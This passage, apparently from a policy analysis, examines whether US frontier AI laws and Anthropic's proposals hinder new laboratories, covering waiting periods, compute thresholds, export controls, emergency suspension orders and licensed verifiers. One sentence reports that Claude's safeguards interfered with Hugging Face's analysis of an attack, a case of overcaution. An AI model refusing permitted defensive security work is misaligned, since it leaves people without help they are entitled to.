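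Waiting would also cost a new laboratory more than an incumbent that has income from existing models. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year with nothing to sell would spend about $247 million in 90 days. Its staff could do other work meanwhile, so the real loss would be smaller, but it could easily exceed anything SB 53 costs a newcomer. Exempting small developers would solve this problem but create a safety risk, because an exempt laboratory could move ahead while others waited.

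Anthropic has accepted some of these burdens itself. It postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and plans to try a 14-day waiting period, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). This is some evidence of sincerity, though 14 days is much less than Amodei wants the law to require.

### Chinese open-weight models

The American Conservative asked whether open-weight models were the real target of these proposals, and singled out cheap Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi K3. American companies that sell closed models have reason to want less of this competition.

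The state safety laws would be a poor way to get it. They reach foreign developers on paper, as Crowell & Moring notes, but are hard to enforce abroad, and some successful Chinese models are far below the computing threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a piece of text), times the number of tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024:

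6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about a thirtieth of the threshold in the state laws and a third of the lower one that Anthropic proposed in June. Newer models may have used much more, but V3 shows that a low-cost rival can compete without coming near the frontier laws' thresholds.

Amodei's trade proposals, by contrast, would directly raise Chinese developers' costs, and Anthropic would gain commercially if they worked. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centers, and take stronger measures against distillation. He argues that a larger American lead would give companies room to develop their models more carefully. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains export controls, which are separate from safety testing.

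Open-weight models also have defensive uses. According to The American Conservative, after the July attack on Hugging Face, the company used GLM, an open-weight model, to analyze the attack because Claude's safeguards interfered. A rule that removed such models from the American market would therefore harm security as well as competition.

### New ways to restrict entry

The FRONTIER Act's power to issue emergency orders comes closest to one that could shut out a newcomer. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's work on a model, or its release or internal use, if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, and until a final order replaced it, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could carry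 up to ten years in prison.

A company that depends on one model would be hurt most. If that model brought in $500 million a year, losing it for 45 days would cost the company about $62 million in sales, while Google could keep selling its other products. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act gives officials the power to suspend a model.

Open-weight developers would also find an order harder to obey. Unless the order said otherwise, it would apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. A startup that had independently downloaded the weights might therefore be free to keep using them. An American website that hosted the files in cooperation with the developer would probably have to stop.

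It would be strange for incumbents to want these orders, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the most likely to be subject to one. Anthropic's September draft replaced them with a much weaker power. A biased official could still use the orders against an unpopular newcomer, but also against Anthropic.

Requiring licensed verifiers could hinder entry. A shortage of licensed firms could delay developers and raise fees, and incumbents might reserve most of the experts. The FRONTIER Act would limit this risk by requiring a licensed verifier only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years. Smaller companies in the middle tier could hire an unlicensed auditor. Amodei's principles could be more restrictive, depending on their thresholds. If every new laboratory had to wait for a licensed tester before releasing its first model,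 the law would resemble the control over entry that Stigler described much more closely than SB 53 or the RAISE Act does.
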